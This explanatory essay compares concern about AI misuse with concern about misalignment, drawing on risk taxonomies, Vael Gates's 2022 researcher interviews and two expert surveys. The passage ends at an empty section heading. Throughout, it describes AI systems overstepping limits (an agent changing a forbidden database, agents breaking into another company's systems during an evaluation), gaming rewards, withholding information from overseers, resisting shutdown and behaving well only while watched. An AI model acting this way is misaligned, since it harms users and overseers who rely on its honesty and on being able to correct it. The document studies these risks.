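# Why AI researchers often worry more about misuse than misalignment, and what this means for safety advocacy

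## Misuse, accident and misalignment: what is being compared

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort its harms by who, if anyone, intended them. For example, a criminal gets a language model to write malware, and a hospital loses its files. A model that advises nurses recommends ten times the right dose of a drug. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task by itself over many steps, is told not to change a company's live database but changes it anyway because that is the quickest way to finish the task.

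The criminal's case is misuse, which is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system. The wrong dose and the altered database are accidents, meaning harm that neither the developer nor the user intended, whatever the cause. The agent is also an example of misalignment, because it behaved in a way that its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment is only one cause of accidents; the wrong dose, for example, may have come from a missing decimal point in the patient's record. If people could no longer correct the agent or switch it off, that would be loss of control. If the company had dropped its safety checks because its competitors had dropped theirs, any resulting harm would be a case of structural risk, which arises from competition, incentives or institutions, with no single culprit or malfunction.

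These distinctions matter because different groups rank the risks differently. Safety researchers, whose main work is reducing the risks of advanced AI, have paid a lot of attention to misalignment. AI researchers at large and the public often name misuse first. A group's concern gap is the difference between the concern it expresses about misuse and the concern it expresses about accidents or misalignment. The size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, depends on who answers, how the question is worded and what the analyst counts as misuse.

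### How analysts divide the risks

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents as a prevailing approach and argued that it left too much out. They defined misuse broadly as people using AI unethically, with malicious use as the clearest case, and gave fake videos and self-guiding drone bombs as examples. They defined accidents as harms from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings. They objected that both labels direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed.

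Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best example is a fatal crash in early 2018 involving one of Uber's self-driving cars. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking, so a better vision system would not have helped. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added a structural perspective, for situations in which changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk.

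Dafoe also co-wrote a Google DeepMind paper that uses four areas instead of three. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but its four areas are intended to cover harm from AI in general.

| Risk area | What happens | Example | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
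| Misuse | A user deliberately has the system cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker attacks critical infrastructure with an AI system's help | Keep dangerous capabilities from bad actors |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | A system gives convincing answers that it "knows" to be false | Better oversight and training, plus limits on what the system can do |
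| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | An agent running a power grid overloads a line, unaware that the line needs maintenance | Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations and systems interact, and no single change would have prevented the harm | AI systems gradually take over political and economic responsibilities | New norms and institutions |

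The distinction depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues use in a special sense. A system "knows" something if the information is present in the system or its training process, even if the system could not put it into words. The wrong dose can therefore be either a mistake or misalignment. If a doctor mentioned an allergy aloud and nobody typed it in, the model lacked the information and made a mistake. If the model had learned in training to agree with whatever the nurse suggested, the fault lies inside the model and the error is misalignment. A survey respondent who says she fears "AI giving bad medical advice" has probably not decided which of the two she means.

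Their definition of misuse is also odd in requiring that the user act against the developer's intent. A company head who ordered the company's own obedient AI to help him seize lasting power would therefore not count as a misuser, although he clearly intends the harm. Under the broader definition given above, such an AI-enabled human takeover is misuse.

Loss of control has no settled place in any of these schemes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports a review of existing definitions that found no consensus policymakers could use. A well-known definition in the 2025 International AI Safety Report covers systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites this definition alongside an AI policy practitioner's remark that the term covers a "very wide spectrum", with a chatbot that gets round a guardrail technically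 qualifying at the mild end. It also describes three degrees of severity: deviation, where the harm stays below national consequence; bounded loss of control, where severe damage is hard but not impossible to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent.

Loss of control can also be active or passive. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists an active form, in which the AI system undermines human control. In the passive form, people stop exercising meaningful oversight, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) mentions competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems' decisions as reasons. Active loss of control is a form of misalignment, while the passive form looks much more like structural risk. Yet some documents use the phrase as the opposite of misuse. *Evaluating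 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the safety framework of the technology company NAVER, which divides the harms people worry about into "loss of control" and "misuse", and reserves loss of control for the severe disempowerment of the human species. Anyone comparing two studies that mention loss of control therefore has to check which meaning the respondents were given.

### Why a system might pursue the wrong goal

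The alignment problem is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users want. Developers shape a modern model's goals by rewarding and correcting its behaviour during training, rather than by writing them in line by line. Shah and colleagues distinguish two ways in which this goes wrong. In specification gaming, the reward is faulty. For instance, human raters tend to favour answers that agree with them, so the model learns to flatter. In goal misgeneralisation, the training data fit more than one goal, and the system picks up an unintended one, which produces bad results only in new situations. Their worked example combines the two. A coding system earns rewards according to how many of its changes go into use. As long as programmers review its work closely, a system whose goal is to write good code behaves much like one whose goal is only to get its changes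 accepted. Once the programmers trust it, check less and grant it more permissions, the system with the second goal starts to push through large amounts of poor code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still describes alignment as an open scientific problem.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals lead to the same sub-goals. A system that schedules trains and a system that designs drugs will each do better if they stay switched on, have more computing power, and prevent people from rewriting their goals. The argument doesn't require malice, only a goal that is slightly off and enough competence at planning. It leaves open whether training produces systems that plan so far ahead. Shah and colleagues, citing work by Steve Omohundro from 2008, think training is likely to reinforce habits such as acquiring resources, seeking influence and hiding bad behaviour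 from overseers. They were much less sure that unwanted long-term goals would develop, which they rated anywhere from "very unlikely" to "plausible". In April 2025, before the incidents of 2026 in which AI agents broke into real systems, they had seen no example of such goals developing. Misuse, such as a criminal using malware, can be understood without either of these ideas.

### Objections to the division

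David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, wants people to stop dividing AI risks into accident and misuse. His post on the forum LessWrong, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023), is about existential risk ("x-risk"), the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He thinks most of that risk from AI is structural, as with climate change, and expects companies to deploy AI recklessly because others will bear most of the harm. Calling the outcome an accident excuses people who should have known better, he argues, and calling it misuse suggests a villain who set out to destroy the world, when almost nobody wants that. He thinks the people involved are just selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

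Katja Grace described a similar case a little over two years earlier in *Misalignment and misuse* (2020). A businessman called Bob buys an AI system that makes strategy for his firm. He suspects that such systems will control everything in a few hundred years, but he buys it anyway, much as firms buy petrol vehicles. The AI systems eventually devote the universe's resources to keeping certain businesses nominally successful. This outcome counts as misuse, misalignment and accident, because Bob got what he chose, the AI systems achieved their goals, and the legislators who left the decision to Bob made an error.

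Several readers of Krueger's post disputed his reading of the word "accident". Rohin Shah, later the lead author of the DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" is the word that suggests no one is to blame. Steven Byrnes made a more important point in the same discussion when he asked how else to distinguish an AGI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on from one that kills everyone because they wanted it to. In his experience, newcomers assume he means the second case, even after he has told them many times that he doesn't. This is one person's anecdote, but it describes the concern gap exactly and gives a practical reason to keep some pair of words for the two cases. Krueger later narrowed the dispute by clarifying that he objects less to the words themselves than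 to using them as if together they covered everything.

Richard Ngo's objection goes further: he would drop misuse and misalignment as categories too. His talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024), which draws on his research at OpenAI, starts from the shift from tools to agents. Once AI systems act by themselves, a person misuses one by telling it to do something harmful, and what follows looks much as it would if the system had started by itself. The technical work therefore overlaps. Monitoring users and monitoring AI behaviour require much of the same machinery, and finding a system that will one day switch to a hidden plan resembles finding one that an attacker has fitted with a secret trigger.

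For policy, Ngo argues that who the actor is matters more than whether the threat is labelled misuse or misalignment. Someone who fears terrorists with bioweapons may want to restrict openly released models, while someone who fears state weapons programmes may want more open release, because states will have the models anyway and defenders need them. A misaligned system on a server in the Bahamas also poses a different threat from one that runs throughout a major military. He proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately, whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

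The usual reply is that different causes call for different remedies, and Shah and colleagues drew up their areas on that basis. They say outright that the areas overlap and do not cover everything. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself off its developer's servers, which would call for defences against both misuse and misalignment. Ngo's overlaps therefore do not count against them, and monitoring and access control appear in their plans for both problems. But the remedies overlap only partly. Vetting customers helps against the malware but not against the agent in the database, whose user was honest. Better training of the agent's goals would have protected the database, but it could also make the system more reliable for a criminal to use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly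 raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Someone who speaks only of misaligned coalitions cannot express that conflict. Ngo's bioweapons example seems to support a different conclusion from his own, that "misuse" is too coarse a category and analysts should split it by actor.

### Four ways of measuring concern

Even with the categories fixed, "concern" can mean different things in different studies. It may be the first worry a respondent names, her rating of each risk on a scale, her choice between two risks, or her estimate of how probable each one is.

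An interviewer asks Maria, an invented respondent, what worries her about AI. She says fraud with cloned voices, because last month a caller with her brother's voice tried to get money out of their mother. On a form, she rates both "people using AI to do harm" and "AI systems acting against their makers' intentions" 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. When she has to pick one, she picks the AI systems, because the police at least know what to do about criminals. Last, she estimates a 3 per cent chance that an attack with AI will kill at least a million people before 2050, and a 1 per cent chance that a misaligned AI will kill nearly everyone before then.

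Maria has put misuse first twice and misalignment first once, and on the rating scale she has no concern gap, but she has not changed her mind at any point. She answered the open question with whatever was freshest in her memory. The scale let her avoid ranking the risks. The forced choice made her rank them but did not measure how far apart she thinks they are. If 70 per cent of a sample choose misuse, every one of them may still think the two risks nearly equal. Her probabilities leave out how bad each disaster would be. Say she expects ten million deaths from the attack and eight billion from the misaligned AI. Multiplying by her probabilities gives 300,000 expected deaths for misuse (0.03 × 10 million) and 80 million for misalignment (0.01 × 8 billion), so her choice of misalignment in the forced choice fits her estimates, even though she thinks misuse is more likely.

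The analyst's decisions can also change the result. A questionnaire that lists fraud, cyberattacks, bioweapons and surveillance beside a single item for misalignment gives respondents four ways to choose misuse and one to choose misalignment. A respondent who writes that companies are racing to release untested systems is describing a structural risk, and an analyst with only two categories must either force that answer into one of them or discard it.

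## Interviews with 97 machine-learning researchers in 2022

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. According to *Interviews*, the project's web page, Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through outside recommendations. About 76 per cent had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. Many of them probably first heard the case for worrying about misalignment in the interview.

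Researchers were invited at random, but the sample was self-selected. Gates recalled that the response rate among the conference authors was usually below 5 per cent, and that those who accepted tended to be sociable, to have time or to want the payment. In a Stanford talk on interim results from 86 of the interviews, Gates (2022) explained that the invitation did not mention the risks of advanced AI, to avoid biasing the sample. This helps reduce self-selection by interest in AI risk, but not by the other traits. Of the 97 researchers, 87 were men, 57 worked in the United States and 38 were doctoral students.

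### The interview and the "CEO AI"

Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates began by asking what excited the researchers most about AI and what worried them most. Health and self-driving cars came up often among the benefits. The worries included biased algorithms, surveillance, manipulation through social media, military uses, and misuse by companies and states. Researchers were therefore raising deliberate harm before Gates had mentioned misaligned systems. Gates then asked what the world would look like in 50 years or more, which most of them had never thought about.

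Gates then turned to AGI, describing the ten years between AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and GPT-3, a language model that could also translate, write some code and do some mathematics. Gates asked whether, if money, talent and better hardware kept coming, there would ever be a system general enough to work as a scientist or run a company, and if so, when. At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 researchers said there would. Of these 73, some of whom gave more than one answer, 32 per cent expected it within 50 years, 40 per cent in 50 to 200 years and 18 per cent later than that, while 28 per cent gave a very wide range. Thirty researchers said at some point that it would never happen, though nine of them also estimated when it might.

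The alignment question described an imaginary chief executive, the "CEO AI", whose owner tells it to maximise profit while trying not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. A human manager would understand roughly what the owner wants, but a machine-learning system needs those wishes in a mathematical form that it can optimise. Gates pointed out that researchers are not very good at putting human values into that form. A system that followed its formula literally might, for example, avoid running out of money by never paying its suppliers. The more of the world it can act on, the more solutions like this it has. Gates asked the researchers what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At some point in their interviews, 55 researchers called the argument valid and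 58 called it invalid, with at least 18 doing both.

The next part of the story applies instrumental convergence to one company. The CEO AI notices that its plans are failing because people keep shutting it down. If a plan needs human approval and the humans want a one-page memo, the AI can leave out whatever might make them refuse. Again, 55 researchers accepted the argument at some point, 36 did not, and six had no recorded answer. In the interim talk, Gates said the researchers were much less agreeable on this argument than on the earlier questions, but the final counts show no more resistance to it than to the alignment argument.

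Gates also asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment, but tended to skip the question with people who had already dismissed AGI or the two arguments. Of the 55 who answered, 13 (almost a quarter) were potentially interested. The share for the whole group would probably be lower, since the 55 exclude many of the people most likely to say no.

### Seventeen researchers who put misuse first

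Gates's standard questions did not include a comparison of misuse with misalignment, but seventeen researchers made one while discussing the two arguments and said that misuse worried them more. According to Gates, they meant people using the systems in very dangerous ways, rather than faults in how developers design them. Eleven researchers said that AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Russia invaded Ukraine while the interviews were under way, and Gates thought the war had influenced these answers.

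Seventeen of the 97 researchers (18 per cent) volunteered that they worried more about misuse than misalignment, but the interviews don't show how many held this view. The other 80 did not reject it. Some of them may have agreed without saying so, and others may never have compared the two risks. The 17 are a majority of the 29 people who added a general remark of this kind, but people who chose to add one may not represent the whole group. Gates had also just presented the case for worrying about misalignment, which may have led some researchers to take misalignment more seriously and prompted others to name what they thought the argument had missed.

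The figure of 17 is approximate, even as a count of volunteers. Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang labelled most of the transcripts, with help and occasional corrections from Gates. Neither worked blind, and nobody rechecked all the labels. A remark that humans are the real problem could plausibly have been labelled either as misuse or as the objection that humans have alignment problems too.

A researcher could put misuse first and still accept part of the alignment argument. In *Interview with cvgig*, an anonymous computational neuroscientist answered the opening question by naming government surveillance and military targeting as the main risks of AI. The neuroscientist thought that AGI was more than 50 years away, and that climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war was much more likely than AI to make society collapse. Yet when Gates presented the CEO AI, the neuroscientist agreed completely that such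 a system would fail to do what its designers wanted, and doubted that a society or even a single company could ever agree on what to tell it. Someone who coded only the first answer would have recorded the worry about misuse but not the agreement about alignment.

### Why researchers doubted the alignment argument

Huang and Gates labelled the reasons people gave for resisting the two arguments, whether or not they also mentioned misuse. These reasons explain why someone might worry little about misalignment, but not why the same person might worry more about misuse. *AI Safety Arguments*, by Trötzmüller and Gates, introduced an interactive guide that presents the most common objections from the interviews with a reply to each. Trötzmüller, who wrote most of the guide, had reservations about the rigour of some of the arguments, and he and Gates both wondered whether so much text arguing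 against readers' objections would make readers hold them more firmly.

Many objections rested on the belief that AGI is far away. Some researchers couldn't see how it would follow from current progress, and others thought it would take a new paradigm, a robot body or a full understanding of the brain. The neuroscientist pointed out that any growth that eventually levels off looks exponential at first, so rapid progress since 2012 proved little about the future. Gates was sympathetic to people who concluded that it was too early to make much progress on alignment. Anyone who worried about alignment in the 1950s could have done little about it, because they knew nothing of deep learning. Today's researchers are in the same position if AGI is 300 years and several breakthroughs away, whereas people can already misuse existing systems.

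This conclusion depends on the long timeline being right, and Gates thought AGI might arrive in 10, 20 or 40 years. The talk cited Metaculus, a forecasting site whose users then expected "weakly general AI" in 2030, meaning a system that could pass a Turing test, do well in an American school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game, among other things. Metaculus's list of AGI questions from July 2026 gave August 2028, so the expected wait had fallen from about eight years to about two. Such a system could still be far from running a company, and a researcher can reasonably believe that full AGI is decades away. The comparison with the 1950s has held up less well, because AI agents that plan and act over many steps now exist and researchers can study how they go wrong.

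Other researchers expected the field to solve alignment in the normal course of development, though the label for this objection covered a very mixed set of remarks. *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* (longtermists give great weight to the far future) contains a good version of the argument. Nobody wants to build unaligned AI, so machine-learning researchers will look for real solutions and won't settle for patches that fail in stronger systems. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes how alignment could continue beyond human ability. Each generation of AI systems would align a successor only slightly more capable than itself, so no system would have to align one vastly smarter. AI systems might also be better than people at interpreting other AI systems.

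*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* rejects both the hope that safety will solve itself and the hope that an "AI scientist" will solve it. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) gives a more specific reason for doubt, which is the "dangerous valley". Better alignment can make a system safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but still too dangerous for the release to benefit society, because outsiders bear part of the harm. This can happen even if everyone involved would prefer an aligned system. The chain of successors works only if people can trust the first system and small errors don't build up from one generation to the next.

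Gates found that some researchers assumed leading companies or governments were already handling the problem. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* compared an estimated 300 full-time technical safety researchers with 100,000 or more people working on machine learning, and counted about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team in a company of about 400. Those numbers are now several years old and are weak evidence about staffing in 2026. Normal development has not solved alignment so far, but the optimists predicted that researchers would solve it before AGI, which could still happen.

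Testing has a good record in other fields. Car makers find most faults on the test track, or at worst after a handful of accidents, and then recall the cars and change the design. Several researchers expected AI developers to find and fix faults in the same way. They are probably right about faults such as a model giving nurses the wrong dose, since a hospital can check the model's answers against known cases before anyone relies on them.

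The comparison works less well for a system that could gain power over the people testing it. *AI safety seems hard to measure* calls this the King Lear problem. Lear had to decide how much power to give his daughters after seeing only how they behaved while he was still king. A system that behaves well while humans are in control may likewise behave differently once it has a chance to take over. *A Closer Look at Before and After* argues that any lesson from the earlier period depends on a theory of how the system will change, and that the theory is first really tested when the system has the opportunity to betray people. Tests can still find many problems, but they can't rule out the failure that safety researchers fear most. Tests can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to an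 August report by METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

Finally, many researchers trusted developers to choose the right objective. Among the 51 people who at some point rejected the argument about shutdown, the two most common reasons were that nobody would design the loss function (the formula that measures a system's errors during training) that way, and that humans or other AI systems would monitor the system. On the first point, Gates described an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its designers wanted it to win races and rewarded it for scoring points, which seems sensible, but the boat found a corner of the course where it could circle forever, collecting bonus items. Gates replied to the second point that a system that reasons better than its overseers may be able to deceive them.

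A stronger form of the objection is that advanced systems may not have an objective in the relevant sense. *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* observes that many classic safety arguments assume a system with two separate parts, an objective and a model of the world. Systems that learn from rewards look more like a collection of rules of thumb that tend to earn reward. Such a system might never pursue a single goal consistently enough to resist being switched off, which makes the CEO AI story less convincing. But the same observation also undermines the researchers' original confidence, because if a system does not simply adopt the reward as its goal, a well-designed reward does not guarantee a good goal. The coding system that learned to get its changes accepted is an earlier example. In 2026, developers therefore still have to find out what training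 produced as well as choose what to reward.

### People as the real danger

Some researchers answered the alignment argument by saying that humans aren't aligned with one another either. Gates had three replies: most people have far less power than an AGI would have, people resemble one another much more than they would resemble an AI, and developers can choose how to build the AI. Gates acknowledged that national leaders are an exception to the first reply, since they can affect a great many people. People who put misuse first have a similar worry, because a ruler with an obedient AGI would have both the AGI's power and human motives.

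*Safeguarding the Safeguards* calls this the "bad principal problem". The principal is the person or organisation the system is aligned with, and if they want to misuse it, better alignment makes things worse. This is the most serious of the five objections because it still applies if AGI is near and alignment research succeeds. Confidence that developers will solve alignment is, if anything, a reason to worry more about this problem.

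David Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto, agreed to publish his conversation under his own name. In Gates's *Interview with David Duvenaud*, he shares the usual safety worry about machines that make themselves more powerful, but wonders why safety researchers don't talk more about runaway governments and social movements. He points to North Korea as proof that a dictatorship can last for 70 years without advanced AI. He thinks humanity has avoided worse because such governments are incompetent and eventually break down, and he expects AI to make control easier. His main concern is that AI will work through existing institutions to misinform everybody, until people willingly vote for their own destruction. He fears both the political danger and the machines that make themselves more powerful, and sees no need to choose between them.

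*Alignment is not all you need* defends alignment research by arguing that society can deal with most misuse through existing measures, such as those against bioterrorism, and by becoming more resilient, for instance by securing critical infrastructure. Misalignment, however, remains unsolved after years of work. This is a reasonable argument about where new research is most needed, but it doesn't show that misalignment is more likely than misuse or would do more damage. It also applies better to misuse by terrorists than to misuse by the governments Duvenaud describes, which would control the protective measures.

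By 2026, AI agents had broken into real systems without anyone instructing them to, which showed that AI systems can do serious harm that no person wanted. The bad principal problem remains, because perfectly obedient agents would still serve a government of the kind Duvenaud described.

### Five to six months later

On 29 July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the researchers to ask whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to take any new action at work. (The other 11 had already agreed to share their transcripts, so Gates did not contact them again.) Of the 82 who replied to the email, 42 (51 per cent) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 per cent) had taken new action.

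Respondents were not asked which beliefs had changed, or in which direction. Among the 47 who had called the alignment argument valid during the interview, 45 per cent reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60 per cent of the others. The interview may have gradually persuaded some of the doubters, or given them more to think about because the subject was newer to them. There was no comparison group of researchers who had talked to Gates about something else, and some people may have said yes out of politeness. The answers do not show whether any of the 17 changed their minds about misuse.

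In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates found it strange that none of the 12 people who took new action had said in the interview that they were interested in alignment research. Some had said no, and others had never answered the question. Researchers who did consider such work wanted concrete technical problems close to their existing work, and general philosophical arguments were not enough. Gates and Collin Burns later tested which reading materials machine-learning researchers found persuasive.

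Gates also looked for characteristics that went with accepting both arguments. Researchers who expected AGI to happen and those at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept them. Those who accepted them also had a higher average h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work. The correlation with university rank was modest (about 0.37 among 67 people), and some of these patterns may be chance because Gates compared many characteristics without correcting for the number of comparisons. People who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were also somewhat more sympathetic. Hearing about the subject may have persuaded them, or they may have heard about it because it already interested them. Severin Field later examined the link between familiarity and concern in a separate survey of AI experts.

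## Two expert surveys that rated AI risks: 2023 and 2025

Gates's standard questions did not include a comparison of misuse with misalignment. Two later surveys come closer, because both used a fixed list that included deliberate and unintended harms. AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that studies the future of AI, sent the first to thousands of AI researchers in October 2023. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland ran the second with specialists in AI risk in late 2025.

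### Eleven scenarios in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third AI Impacts survey in a series that began in 2016. Its lead author, Katja Grace, also invented the example of the businessman Bob and his strategy software. The team emailed researchers who had published in 2022 at six leading venues, including the two conferences Gates drew from, and 2,778 people replied. To keep the questionnaire short, the team put most questions to only a random subset of participants.

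A list of eleven worrying scenarios went to 1,345 people, who said how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. These five most often received "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern | Who intends the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of false information, such as deepfakes | 86% | Usually a person, though a model can also spread errors by accident |
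| Manipulation of large-scale public opinion | 79% | A person, if someone directs the system |
| Dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | A person |
| Authoritarian rulers controlling their populations | 73% | A person |
| Worse economic inequality | 71% | Usually nobody; the harm is structural |

The scenario closest to misalignment ranked below these five, so at most 71 per cent of respondents gave it that much concern. The share was above 30 per cent, as it was for every scenario on the list. The shares for the two clearest cases of misuse, the dangerous groups and the authoritarian rulers, were therefore at least two percentage points higher.

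This order is weaker evidence than it looks. Respondents rated each scenario separately rather than ranking them, and six of the eleven each drew at least substantial concern from more than half the sample. Grace and colleagues also point out that a scenario can deserve concern because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that their results can't separate these reasons. Deepfakes were already common in 2023, so a respondent could have rated them highly on likelihood alone.

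### Alignment and extinction in the same survey

Other questions in the survey dealt with misalignment more directly. One set began with the argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Gates illustrated the same problem with the CEO AI. Of the respondents, 41 per cent called it a very important problem and another 13 per cent placed it among the most important in the field. 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today, perhaps because, like some of Gates's researchers, they thought AGI was far away.

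Respondents also estimated how likely at least some leading AI systems were to have each of eleven traits in 2043. About 82 per cent thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69 per cent expected them to often behave in ways that surprise people. Only one trait, taking actions to attain power, had a median answer below an even chance. Many researchers therefore seem to have accepted the part of the safety argument that says systems will pursue their instructions in ways nobody foresaw, but doubted the part about instrumental convergence. Someone with both views would expect many accidents from AI but few that threaten humanity.

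Yet the same survey produced high estimates of extinction. Grace and colleagues wrote three versions of the question and gave each respondent only one:

- The probability that future AI advances cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent (1,321 people).
- The probability that humans' inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same outcome had a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 19.4 per cent (661 people).
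- The probability that AI advances cause it within the next 100 years had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 14.4 per cent (655 people).

The second version drew higher answers on average, which is puzzling because extinction through loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances of any kind. No single respondent contradicted themselves, since different people answered the two versions. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, and chance would not usually produce a three-point difference between the means in groups of this size. The medians were also 5 and 10 per cent in the 2022 survey.

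The most likely explanation is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific story more probable than the general claim that contains it. Respondents had to think of a cause themselves when the question mentioned only "future AI advances", but were given one when it mentioned "inability to control". If so, researchers' concern about losing control partly depends on whether the question mentions it. Naming misuse might have raised the estimates just as much, or more. AI Impacts didn't ask about extinction through deliberate harm, so the survey doesn't show which of the two causes researchers thought more likely to end humanity.

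Depending on the version, 41 to 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent. People who gave such estimates were not dismissing misalignment when they rated deepfakes above it.

The survey also found that 70 per cent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. This figure is a poor measure of concern about misalignment, because the question defined safety research broadly enough to include both research on existential risk and policy research on how to spread the benefits of AI. Half the respondents saw a definition that also included work on biased models, and their answers barely differed from the others'.

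### Sample, wording and funding

Only 15 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts reached took part. People who already worried about AI may have been keener to answer, which would inflate the extinction estimates. Grace and colleagues reply that they described the topic only as the future of AI progress, offered everyone 50 dollars or an equivalent reward, and sent several reminders. Only about 10 per cent of participants had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans, so committed worriers can't have made up most of the sample. But the emails named some of the team and linked to the earlier, well-publicised surveys.

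The team also looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry were 61 per cent as likely to respond as the average person on the list, women 66 per cent, and people with at least 1,000 citations 69 per cent. These characteristics had little connection with when respondents expected human-level AI or how well they thought it would turn out, although women tended to expect less extreme outcomes. This is reassuring about the forecasts but less so about the concern gap, because Grace and colleagues did not report the same check for the eleven scenarios, and nobody knows how the 85 per cent who didn't respond would have ranked them.

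Respondents who had thought a lot about such machines gave a higher median chance of extinction than those who had thought little (9 against 5 per cent). The paper's appendix is inconsistent about how far this pattern extends. In one table, 71 per cent of the people who had thought a lot put more than a 10 per cent chance on an extremely bad outcome, but in another, the median for people who had thought more is 5 per cent. These figures can't both be right if the groups are the same, so the 71 per cent figure is best left out of any argument that thinking about AI makes researchers more worried.

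Wording had even larger effects on the forecasts. When AI Impacts asked when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. When it asked about every *occupation*, the forecast didn't reach 50 per cent until 2116. The team admits that if two similar questions produce answers about 70 years apart, neither answer is a reliable guide. A ranking within one list is somewhat more reliable, because every scenario shares the same instructions and rating scale. But each scenario still has its own wording, and "deepfakes" and "engineered viruses" are easier to picture than a badly specified goal.

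Open Philanthropy, which has also funded much of the research on risks from advanced AI, funded the survey. The choice of questions reflects the foundation's interest in extinction, and a critic could reasonably suspect that the survey gives the subject too much space. But the funding is a poor explanation for the order of the scenarios, because pressure from the funder should have moved misalignment up the list, and it ranked below the scenarios about deepfakes and dictators.

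### How the Delphi panel worked

The second survey asked experts to estimate harm as well as report their concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covered 272 experts from 37 countries. Experts qualified with at least two years in a relevant job, such as in AI governance or at an AI research lab, or with at least three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. Most worked at universities or other research organisations, and only nine reported working for a leading AI company. The panel therefore represents neither AI researchers in general nor the safety researchers who concentrate on misalignment.

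The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times without meeting. In September 2025 each expert gave estimates and could add reasons. In October the experts saw the whole panel's answers and anonymous comments, and could change their own answers. A third round in November worked the same way, and 214 experts completed all three. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others, and the comments can clear up disagreements caused only by different readings of a definition. People may still drift towards the average just because it is the average, so agreement in the last round does not prove that the panel is right.

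The list had 24 risks, taken from a catalogue that MIT researchers had compiled from 74 earlier frameworks. Experts estimated severity only for the risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about. For each one, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. On the scale for deaths, a "substantial" harm caused between 1 and 99 casualties, a "severe" one up to a million deaths, and a "catastrophic" one more than a million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence. Other scales included money, infrastructure, the environment, democracy and privacy, with catastrophic financial losses starting at 100 billion dollars.

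Suppose an expert gives a risk 10 points for negligible harm, 20 for minor, 30 for substantial, 25 for severe and 15 for catastrophic. The last 15 points mean she thinks there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the levels are numbered 1 to 5, her expected severity is 3.15 (0.10 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.15 × 5).

Each expert rated the risks twice, under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they are doing but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make sensible and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary tests and another a strict licensing law.

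### Weapons and misalignment compared

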